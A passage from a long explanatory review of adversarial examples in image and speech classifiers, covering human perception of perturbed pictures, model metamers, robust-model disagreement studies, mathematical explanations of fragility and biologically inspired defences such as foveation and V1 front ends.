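These effects are much larger than the shift of two percentage points that Veerabadran and colleagues found with changes of up to two brightness steps, but the perturbations were also much larger. Their length was 30, a root-mean-square change of about 20 of the 255 brightness steps. According to Gaziv and colleagues' demonstration page, attack studies typically use lengths up to 3, or about two steps, and two natural photographs are typically about 130 apart. If concentrated in 15% of the picture, a perturbation of length 30 can change every colour value there by about 50 steps, which is enough to draw a muzzle or a wing.

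Gaziv and colleagues call a perturbation of length 30 small because people still recognise photographs with random noise of that size, as reported in the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. This test rules out the amount of change as the explanation for people's answers, but it does not show that they misperceived the altered pictures. If a perturbation adds enough of a dog to a photograph of a bird, "dog" may be a reasonable answer. A viewer who saw parts of both animals still had to press one button, and nobody asked the participants whether the picture looked altered.

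The experiment is better evidence about the model. An ordinary model changes its answer because of patterns that mean nothing to people, but the changes to an image that move an adversarially trained model towards "dog" often look to people like parts of a dog. This also held for photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the target class 55% of the time. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) extends the approach to neurons in monkeys' visual cortex.

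The match between model and people was incomplete. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed those of a second network with the same design and training. Raising the perturbation budget used in training from 3 to 10 did not bring the model closer to people, and perturbations made with the model trained at 10 disrupted people's answers less at any given size.

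### Model metamers

Gaziv and colleagues tested whether changes that affect a model also affect people. A model could pass that test and still respond the same way to two inputs that people find completely different. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues looked for such cases in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same because they produce the same response in the eye. A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same internal activity in a model as a natural input does.

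Feather and colleagues recorded the activity of one stage of a network in response to a natural picture or sound. They then used the gradient to change random noise until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Later stages receive only that stage's output, so they also respond in nearly the same way, and the network gives both inputs the same label.

Suppose one stage of a model keeps only the average of each pair of neighbouring pixels. The pairs (10, 20) and (30, 0) both become 15, and no later stage can recover the difference. If a model discards only information that people don't need for recognition, people should still recognise its metamers, which are different inputs that produce the same activations at a given stage.

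Feather and colleagues first tested ten vision networks, including two that then led a benchmark for predicting activity in the visual cortex. For each stage of a network, they generated metamers, which are images that produce nearly the same activity at that stage as a photograph does. People sorted the metamers into 16 classes. Their accuracy fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks recognised the metamers as well as the original photographs. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, and training networks to rely less on texture did not make their metamers easier for people to recognise.

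For speech, Feather and colleagues used two networks that identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Twenty people did the same task by typing part of the word and choosing from a list of 793, so the chance of guessing correctly was about 1 in 800. They recognised words much better in metamers from the networks' early stages than in those from late stages, which sounded like noise.

A metamer is the reverse of an adversarial example when people can no longer recognise it but the model's answer stays the same. Adversarial training targets only adversarial examples, so it was not obvious that it would help with metamers.

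Adversarial training made metamers from both vision and speech networks easier for people to recognise. For vision, it helped in every case, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. For speech, training with adversarial changes to the waveform helped in four of five comparisons, and training with changes to the cochleagram, a kind of spectrogram modelled on the inner ear, helped more. Even so, metamers from late stages remained harder to recognise than natural pictures and sounds in every network tested.

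A network's robustness, however, did not reliably predict how recognisable its metamers were. Across 26 vision networks the correlation was 0.73, but this came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. With so few networks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

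A comparison of two modified versions of AlexNet is clearer evidence that equally robust networks can discard different amounts of the information people use. One version smooths its internal signals before reducing their resolution, and the other begins with a stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. They resisted attacks about equally well, but people found metamers from the smoothing network much easier to recognise.

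Like people, other networks failed to recognise most metamers made from the late stages of ordinary networks. Across all stages, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. This suggests that much of the mismatch comes from quirks of individual networks rather than a general difference between machines and people. People might have individual quirks too, but nobody can compute a metamer for a particular person. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and smoothing both reduced these quirks, so a recognition system need not have them to the same degree.

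Passing the metamer test would prove little on its own, because a model that copied its input without processing it would pass perfectly. Failing is more informative because it rules a model out as a full account of human recognition, although the brain may still use some of the features the model computes.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changes ordinary pictures so much that people should no longer recognise them, while keeping the model's answers correct. On CIFAR-10, the largest changes averaged about 74 brightness steps. The attacked model still got every picture right, with almost complete confidence, while a network of a different design got 49% right. A network with adversarial training was just as easy to attack this way.

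Most of Borji's evidence about recognisability comes from tests that used other networks in place of people, and the test with real people had only five participants. Random noise of the same size made the pictures even harder for the second network to recognise, so the attack is unusual in that the first network's answer does not change.

### Pictures that split robust models

Reznik and colleagues tested likeness to people by making pictures on which two adversarially trained models disagree. They used the four ImageNet models in the table above. For each pair of models and two classes A and B, they searched for a picture x that minimises

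−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from the first and second model. If the classes are "lion" and "race car", the search looks for a picture that one model confidently calls a lion and the other a race car.

They searched only among the outputs of BigGAN, a network that generates images, to keep the pictures from turning into noise. They used an evolutionary method, which needs the models' scores but not their gradients. They made three pictures for each combination of the six pairs of models and 56 ordered pairs of classes, or 1,008 in total. Sixty people each judged 168 pictures by choosing between the two labels, so every picture had ten answers.

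On the pictures made to split it from another model, each model agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. These figures look like guessing, but their average had to be 50%. The two models always give opposite answers, so each human answer matches exactly one of them. If people agree with the first model at a rate a, they agree with the second at a rate 1 − a, and

(a + 1 − a) / 2 = 50%.

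Each of the four models appeared in the same number of pairs, so the overall average must also be 50%, which matches the published figures.

The average score on disagreements would be the same even for very good models. Suppose two models each agree with people on 950 of 1,000 pictures and make their 50 mistakes on different ones. They disagree on 100 pictures, and each is right on half of those. If each makes 400 mistakes instead, again on different pictures, they disagree on 800 and each is still right on half, so their scores on disagreements are the same despite eight times as many mistakes.

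Reznik and colleagues answer that an individual model could have agreed with people more often than chance. For each of the four models, they simulated people whose choices followed that model's probabilities, with enough randomness to match the inconsistency of real participants. Each model agreed with its simulated people 85.5% to 87.9% of the time on its own pictures. In the real experiment, no model came close to that level of agreement, and people did not significantly favour either model in any of the six pairs.

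This shows that none of the four models was much more like people than the others, but not how far all four were from people, because a model that did better would necessarily have made the others look worse. The individual figures are still useful because people judged the pictures fairly consistently. The majority answer of the other nine viewers predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time. Even when people said they were certain, each model agreed with them only about half the time.

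The stronger evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained models that played no part in making the pictures, so nothing forced their agreement with people towards 50%. On average, a model agreed with an individual person on 67.3% of pictures, while two people agreed on 81.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0). The best of the 17 reached only 73.2%. Pairs of these models agreed on 67.2% of pictures, about as often as a model agreed with a person.

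The comparison still puts the models at some disadvantage to people. Reznik and colleagues chose pictures on which two models disagreed, without selecting for disagreement between people. They removed models closely related to those used in the search, but the remaining 17 included others of similar design and training, which may share some of the same weaknesses. The 67.3% agreement is therefore probably lower than it would be on ordinary photographs.

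BigGAN's pictures also lie far outside the small region around each training photograph in which adversarial training keeps a model's answer stable. As Reznik and colleagues acknowledge, the models' training had not prepared them for such pictures. People still judged these unfamiliar pictures fairly consistently, and the models' answers often differed from theirs.

All 21 models were adversarially trained, so the study cannot show whether such training makes a model perceive more like people do. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte that did compare ordinary and adversarially trained models, using simpler pictures. When the two kinds of model classified a picture differently, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained one. Pictures that two adversarially trained models classified differently were often unrecognisable, so Reznik and colleagues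 used an image generator.

Ordinary classifiers also divide ambiguous pictures differently from people. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) generated 300 pictures ranging from mostly duck to mostly rabbit. Eight classifiers were generally more likely than people to answer "rabbit". It is unclear whether this comes from their training or from something in the generated pictures. The same test on adversarially trained classifiers would show whether their boundary between duck and rabbit is closer to the human one.

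Among the 17 additional models in the study by Reznik and colleagues, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people. Agreement did not correlate significantly with accuracy or model size, and the estimated correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15. Seventeen models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but Feather and colleagues had found much the same with metamers. Adversarial training seems to make models somewhat more like people, but among models that have already had it, robustness ranking is a poor guide to which one judges pictures most like a person.

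## Mathematical explanations of why classifiers are so easily fooled

Adversarial training makes classifiers harder to fool, but it does not explain why ordinary training leaves them so vulnerable. Researchers have looked for the cause in the way many small changes add up, in the training data, in the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions and, most recently, in the huge variety of inputs that a network assigns to the same class.

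### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation is that thousands of tiny changes, all pushing the score the same way, add up to a large shift, as in the toy model with 3,072 inputs. If this is the whole cause, a single step along the gradient should work about as well as any other attack, and larger images should be easier to attack.

However, a weighted sum alone does not make larger pictures easier to attack. If we copy every pixel of the toy picture into a 7 by 7 block and keep the weights the same size, the aligned shift grows 49-fold, from 0.96 to 47, but so does the picture's own score, from 0.5 to 24.5, so the attack is as hard as before. A linear model is fragile when it relies on many weak cues, but the linear account does not explain why training produces models that rely on them.

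Real pictures get easier to attack as their resolution rises. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixels but not the content. Across several kinds of network, including some designed to be robust, attacks needed smaller changes to reach a given success rate at higher resolutions. They leave open whether this comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

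Attacks with many small steps work better than single-step attacks, which is a more serious problem for the linear account. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) therefore conclude that the curvature of the network's function matters too.

They also cite a 2016 paper by Tanay and Griffin, who argued that classifiers are easily fooled because their boundaries "tilt". If photographs of cats and dogs are points on a tabletop, the boundary is like a flat board passing through the table between the two groups. The board separates them just as well when it is tilted until it is almost parallel to the table, but it then passes just above one group and just below the other. A photograph one unit from the line where the board meets the table is one unit from an upright board, but only 0.09 units from a board at 5 degrees to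 the table. A tiny step off the table, a direction in which photographs hardly vary, is then enough to cross the boundary.

### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a classifier trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it or make sense of it. An attacker can then fool the classifier by changing the faint patterns and leaving the visible ones alone.

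Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker changes every picture, within the budget, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. If the average is 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the feature helps with ordinary pictures, but under attack its average is −0.2 and it points to the wrong class. They call this a useful, non-robust feature.

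Ordinary training rewards accuracy without an attack, so it can favour such features even when robust ones are available. Suppose a classifier has two measurements of each animal. The first averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both follow independent bell curves, the most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, but if an attacker can move each measurement by 0.2, its accuracy falls to 7.6%. A classifier that ignores the second measurement is right 84.1% of the time without an attack and 78.8% with one.

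To test whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a different target class and computed a small perturbation that made the classifier return it.
3. They labelled the altered photograph with the target class. A picture that still looked like a cat might now carry the label "deer".
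4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures and labels, then tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The perturbations had an L2 length of at most 0.5, or about two brightness steps per colour value on average. Ilyas and colleagues chose the target classes at random in one version of the experiment and by a fixed rule in the other, such as every cat becoming a "deer". They also repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

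| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer. A classifier that learned from the visible content would call an ordinary cat a deer and get almost everything wrong. The new classifier was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned must also occur in ordinary photographs.

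The account also explains why perturbations transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same faint patterns, changing those patterns will affect both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule pictures. When given ordinary training instead, the designs that had learned most from those pictures were fooled most often by perturbations made to fool the original classifier.

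In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the faint patterns from the training set. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until both produced nearly the same activity in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the altered pictures produced a classifier with some robustness. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both classifiers were trained the same way, so the difference in robustness must have come from the data.

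### Replies to the relabelling experiment

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these claims. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran had both been sceptical, but each reproduced the relabelling experiment, according to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019).

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the perturbations also carried faint traces of visible features. When the labels are random, the pictures' visible content is unrelated to them, so even a weak trace of a dog in the pictures labelled "dog" could teach a classifier something. He trained a simple classifier that could use only ten features with proven robustness. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the random-label set, well above guessing, and a more complex classifier might have found more. On the fixed-rule set it reached only 6.8%,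 worse than guessing. Visible features therefore explain part of the random-label result, but Goh found no sign that they explain the fixed-rule one. The right comparison for his 23.5% is the CIFAR-10 total of 63.3%. He uses 88%, which matches the ImageNet result.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using patterns that other networks share. At each step, Nakkiran's attack pushed the target network towards the wrong class while pushing ten other networks towards the correct one. He then repeated the fixed-rule experiment, changing each label to the next class in the list. The last two columns show how often the newly trained network gave an ordinary photograph its correct label and how often it gave the next one.

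| Perturbations | Fool the target network | Transfer to a new network | Correct label | Next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled their target almost every time, but they rarely fooled other networks, and the new network learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs from them. Some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of a single network. His PGD results also qualify the original experiment. Under the L∞ limit, the new network gave the next label more often than the correct one, so it had learned more from the visible content than from the perturbations. How much a network learns from the perturbations depends on the attack and how large a change it may make.

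Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Each picture was all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can tell the pictures apart even after changes of 0.9 to every value. But a deep network trained until it had memorised almost all 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, so overfitting caused the weakness in this case.

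Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept both results. They argue that correcting errors such as overfitting will not eliminate all adversarial examples, because some exploit patterns that do predict the label. They say they never claimed that such patterns cause all adversarial examples, or that the data alone cause them.

Nakkiran also objects that the definition of a non-robust feature is empty. One can add to a robust feature the strength of some faint pattern that never occurs in photographs. The new feature has the same value as the old one on every real picture, but an attacker can change it at will by adding the pattern. Any useful feature therefore has a non-robust version. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such mixtures, but a mixture cannot explain the fixed-rule result, because the attack would change only the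 useless part, and the new classifier would still learn the wrong labels from the useful part.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how useful the faint patterns are. They made training sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and used each for ordinary training with labels and for three kinds of training without labels: matching different versions of the same picture, filling in hidden parts of a picture, and removing noise. They tested how well a simple classifier could work from what each network had learned, as a fraction of the result with ordinary pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest fraction across the four kinds of training was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, another collection of small photographs, non-robust features reached 0.65 with labels but only 0.14 with noise removal,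 compared with 0.86 for robust features with noise removal.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for training with labels rather than real features of the images. The disagreement is partly about words, because Ilyas and colleagues claimed only that the features predict labels. Li and colleagues had also extracted the features from networks trained with labels, which gave that kind of training an advantage. Their result still suggests why people might not pick up the same patterns, since people learn much of what they know about the visible world without labels. Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack on classifiers trained on the supposedly robust pictures and found little robustness under an L∞ limit, which weakens the companion experiment.

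### Errors close to every picture

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from a less mysterious weakness, which is that classifiers make mistakes on noisy pictures. Add random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every value of a picture, and let μ be the share of noisy versions that the model gets wrong. If the boundary of the error region is flat, the L2 distance from the original picture to the nearest error is

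−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share μ of the curve below it. If σ is 0.1 and the model gets 1% of the noisy pictures wrong, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 picture is much farther from the original, at 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54.

As in the toy model, very little of the random noise points in the direction that matters, which here is straight toward the boundary. An attacker can put the whole change in that direction.

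Ford and colleagues compared this formula with the nearest errors that PGD could find for several networks. For most pictures, the distance to the nearest error was close to what the formula predicted from the network's error rate in noise. In one ImageNet example, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy versions of a panda as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted an error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found another error at 0.024, so a single flat boundary does not account for all the errors near a picture. The general agreement still supports a modest version of the linear account, since the formula is exact for a linear model.

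The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that the boundary does not have to be flat. Among all error regions with the same probability μ, one with a flat boundary is farthest from the typical noisy picture. So if a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy pictures wrong, and μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within a distance of −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) from an error. This guarantee does not cover the clean original.

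Veerabadran and colleagues take this to apply to any classifier, human or machine. Ford and colleagues discuss models, but the inequality doesn't depend on how the classifier works. If people misjudged 1% of small pictures with noise of σ = 0.1, half of all such noisy pictures would lie within 0.23 of one that people get wrong, an average change of about one brightness step per colour value. If people misjudged only one in a million, the distance would be 0.48, or about two brightness steps. On this argument, people can avoid having errors nearby only if they make almost no errors at all.

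The argument assumes, however, that noise never changes the correct answer, although a heavily disturbed picture may not have a correct answer. It also assumes that the classifier gets a fixed set of pictures wrong. An ordinary network gives the same picture the same answer every time, but a person may press the wrong key or look away. Such mistakes do not depend on the picture, so nothing about nearby pictures can be inferred from them. No experiment could separate them from true errors that occur at a rate of one in a million.

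Even if people would misclassify some images close to noisy pictures, experimenters have no gradient to find them. Veerabadran and colleagues add that people and networks may have different adversarial examples. The theorem could therefore hold even if no perturbation computed on a network fooled people.

### What happens if the classifier makes no mistakes

Some theorems do without errors altogether. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe one by Shafahi and colleagues, which treats a picture as a point in a cube with one dimension for each colour value. It assumes that no class is packed too densely into any part of the cube and that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the class in question. If U is the highest density of the class, a randomly chosen member is either misclassified already or has a picture with a different answer within distance ε, with probability at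 least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

For a class spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and the probability at ε = 1 is at least 99.3%. A distance of 1 is very short in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, where two random points are typically about 22.6 apart.

The theorem applies even to a perfect classifier because it covers any change of answer, right or wrong. If the true classes lie that close together, a perfect observer should change the answer too. The result is therefore less alarming than it sounds, since a correct change of answer is not what people usually mean by being fooled.

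Real photographs break the assumption about density. Almost no random arrangement of pixels looks like a cat, so photographs of cats occupy a tiny part of the cube and U is enormous. If they filled a millionth of it, U would be at least a million, and the formula at ε = 1 would give a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the space each class occupies shrinks exponentially as the resolution rises. They also cite a proof by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this way. Concentration alone doesn't guarantee robustness, but it means these theorems don't rule out that a machine or a person could classify photographs robustly.

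### A theorem about convolutional networks

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, make no assumption about how pictures are distributed. Their theorem, from February 2026, concerns convolutional networks that choose between two classes according to whether the output is positive or negative. It has these conditions:

- The weights are random draws from bell curves, as at the start of training.
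- The number of layers is fixed, while the number of positions in the input, such as pixels, is large.
- The number of channels (values stored at each position) does not grow too much from one layer to the next. It is at most the number of positions and at least a constant times its logarithm.
- The activation function, which each layer applies to its sums, is smooth, is zero at zero and has bounded first and second derivatives. Its slopes at r and −r are never both close to zero. This excludes ReLU, a common activation with a sharp corner, but allows smooth versions of it.
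- No input value exceeds 1 in size.

For any such input, with probability at least 95% over the random weights, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the network's answer. The bound depends on the number of layers and the activation function, but not on the size of the input. If most of the N input values are not close to zero, the length of the whole input x grows like √N, so the step is at most a constant times

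‖x‖ / √N.

Ignoring the constant, this is about 1.8% of the length of a CIFAR-10 picture and 0.26% of the length of a picture with 150,528 values. Daniely and Mehalel show that essentially no smaller change would work in general, because a random linear classifier needs a change of this order.

The proof combines three facts that hold with high probability. The output is no larger than some constant a, the gradient is at least C long, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope along an attacker's path therefore stays at or above 2C/3, and over that distance the output moves by at least

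(2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3,

which is more than a and enough to change its sign. This argument covers a path that follows the gradient continuously, and a more technical version covers the single step. For these networks, Daniely and Mehalel have in effect proved what Goodfellow and colleagues assumed, that the function is nearly linear over the distance that matters.

The theorem concerns untrained networks, which don't recognise anything, so changing their answers doesn't make them mistake one object for another. It also doesn't cover whether training would remove the weakness or make it worse. But it shows that a network can be fragile before it has seen any data, so useful but faint patterns in the training set cannot be the only cause.

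### How much of image space a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all pictures that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then measure how many dimensions the samples span.

One of their measures is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along the set's main directions, the ratio is

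(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

One measure of dimension gives 3 for three equal variances but 1.04 for variances of 10, 0.1 and 0.1, because nearly all the variation in the second case lies in one direction. The other measure estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound for the networks.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the "cat" set had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Photographs of one class had a participation ratio of about 10, and the neighbour method gave about 20 for them. On ImageNet, an ordinary network's sets spanned more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. Results were similar for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, even with a caption of random letters.

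Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills so much of the space that every picture is close to it. To make this precise, they treat the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a cube with D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is a kind of average radius. The 6 appears because two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, and each dimension in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds that amount. With D = 3,072, the dimension term is

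- for d = 20: 3,052/6 ≈ 508.7
- for d = 3,060: 12/6 = 2.

The average squared distance between two random pictures is 512, so a 20-dimensional set is about as far away as any random picture. The radius term adds nothing for d = 20, but with the radii used in the paper it adds about 11 for d = 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues give a total of about 50 for a set with all 3,072 dimensions, although their formula gives about 11. Both values exceed the squared change of about 3 that a budget of 8/255 allows. The ellipsoid illustrates the trend but doesn't show that an attack within the usual budget will succeed.

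They then tested, on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, whether networks with higher robust accuracy have confident sets with fewer dimensions, and whether sets with fewer dimensions are farther from random pictures. Both predictions held. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, while the squared distance rose from near zero to about 600. Most samples still looked like noise. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only in the most robust networks, where those classes had unusually low dimensions, with participation ratios between 80 and 140 in one of these networks.

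The two results are less independent than they seem. Random noise has a participation ratio of almost 3,072. If a network becomes 90% confident after a tiny change, its samples are still almost pure noise, so their dimension must be close to the maximum. A short distance therefore produces a high dimension in this test, whichever is the cause. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the effect of robustness. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about ordinary photographs they classify correctly, so some of their sets may be smaller just because they are less confident about everything.

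### Photographs are not everything people would call a cat

The comparison with people is also flawed because Salvatore and colleagues measured the networks' sets by searching through all possible pictures, but used a collection of photographs for people. People would also recognise cats in drawings, in false colours and behind a dirty window. They would certainly recognise a cat in a photograph with faint, independent noise in every pixel. That noise can point in any of the 3,072 directions, so strictly speaking the set of pictures people call "cat" has all 3,072 dimensions, like the network's.

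Faint noise barely changes the participation ratio. If photographs have a ratio of 10 and their pixel values have a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range, noise of eight brightness steps raises the ratio only to 10.3. Larger variations raise it more. If a cat fills half the frame and random colours fill the rest, the ratio rises to about 54, and if the cat fills a quarter, to about 234, close to the figure for the most robust networks. These calculations are rough, and a cat that small might be hard to recognise in a picture 32 pixels wide. But they show that the figure of 10 depends on what people choose to photograph as well as on what they can recognise.

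If both sets have full dimension, the term (D − d)/6 is zero for both and cannot explain the difference between people and networks, but the radius term still can. A full-dimensional set with an average radius of 1 lies at a squared distance of about 468 from a random picture, almost as far as a 20-dimensional set. The distance then depends on how far the set extends in each direction, not on how many directions it has. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to measure how far they can change a picture in each of many directions before people stop calling it a cat.

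This objection does not affect the simpler mismatch seen in fooling images, where networks confidently label as "cat" pictures that look like noise to people.

### Which explanations fit together, and which apply to sound

These explanations mostly answer different questions, and all of them can be partly right. The linear account describes how tiny changes add up, and Ilyas and colleagues give a reason why training leads a network to rely on the weak cues that make this possible. Ford and colleagues link the distance to the nearest error with the mistakes a network makes in ordinary noise. Daniely and Mehalel show that a network may be fragile before training, which fits the finding that the training data affect how fragile it is afterwards.

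Salvatore and colleagues see more of a conflict with Ilyas and colleagues. A network that merely ignored certain patterns would accept any amount of them, so its confident sets should not shrink. But the confident sets of robust networks are much smaller. This is evidence against non-robust features being the only cause of adversarial examples, though Ilyas and colleagues never claimed they were. The clearest conflict is between the claim that high dimensions make adversarial examples inevitable and the evidence that real classes are too concentrated for the proofs of that claim to apply.

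All the experiments described here used pictures, but some of the mathematics also applies to sound. One second of speech, sampled 16,000 times, is a list of 16,000 numbers. If noise causes errors 1% of the time, the formula of Ford and colleagues puts the nearest error about 54 times closer to the original recording than a typical noisy version is. This assumes that the boundary is flat and that any wrong transcript counts as an error. The linear argument applies to any long list of numbers, although Carlini and Wagner found that a single step could not make a speech recogniser output a chosen phrase. Daniely and Mehalel's result covers inputs arranged along a line, such as sound samples, but not recurrent networks or outputs with more than two classes.

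The other two accounts would need new experiments. Researchers could repeat the relabelling experiment with spoken words, by perturbing recordings of "yes" until a recogniser returns "no", labelling them "no" and testing whether a new recogniser trained on them correctly recognises ordinary speech. They could also measure the dimensions of the set of sounds that a recogniser confidently classifies as one word. The noise-like metamers that Feather and colleagues made from speech networks suggest that this set, too, would include many sounds that no person would recognise.

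## What in human sight and hearing might give protection

Researchers have proposed several things that may protect people from adversarial perturbations: filtering in the eye, the ear and the early visual areas of the brain; reliance on shape; time to look again; knowledge of context; and experience of a moving, three-dimensional world. Only filtering has had much direct testing. Researchers build an imitation of it into a network and then attack the network. The idea that context and experience protect people is still conjecture.

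### Filtering in the eye and ear

People see sharply in less than 1% of the visual field, around the point they are looking at. Detail and colour fade with distance from that point. Many adversarial patterns depend on fine detail spread over the whole picture, so an eye that blurs most of the picture might remove much of the pattern.

Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) imitated the uneven spacing of light-sensitive cells in the retina in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*. Their network sampled the picture densely around each of five points in turn, and sparsely elsewhere, then averaged the five sets of scores. For perturbations of up to 0.02, or about five brightness steps, the gain in accuracy under attack ranged from zero to about 30 percentage points. One comparison network averaged over five ordinary crops, so the gain did not come only from using five views.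 The uneven sampling made little difference against larger perturbations.

*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (Shah and Raj, 2023) describes R-Blur, a method that blurs a picture and fades its colour with distance from the fixation point. A second network chose five fixation points where a person would probably look. On perturbed pictures, R-Blur was 12 to 25 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network. Adversarial training did better against attacks, but R-Blur did better against strong ordinary distortions. R-Blur also adds random noise to every picture, so some of the gain may come from the noise, although blur and faded colour both contributed when Shah and Raj tested them separately.

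The cochlea separates sound into frequencies. This cannot explain much of the difference between people and machines, because speech recognisers usually begin with a similar analysis, the spectrogram, and Carlini and Wagner computed their gradients through it. Auditory masking explains why listeners miss some perturbations, but not why the ones they do hear rarely change what words they understand.

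Nerve cells respond a little differently each time to the same sound or picture, and this randomness may also give protection. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that similar noise inside auditory models made them more robust to adversarial perturbations. Noise also mattered most in the best-known attempt to copy part of the visual brain.

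### A front end modelled on visual cortex

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many of its cells respond to edges and stripes of a particular orientation and fineness. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) compared 30 image classifiers with recordings from 102 V1 neurons in macaque monkeys. Networks that better predicted the neurons' responses tended to be more accurate on images with very small adversarial perturbations, with a correlation of 0.85. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* describes a similar link.

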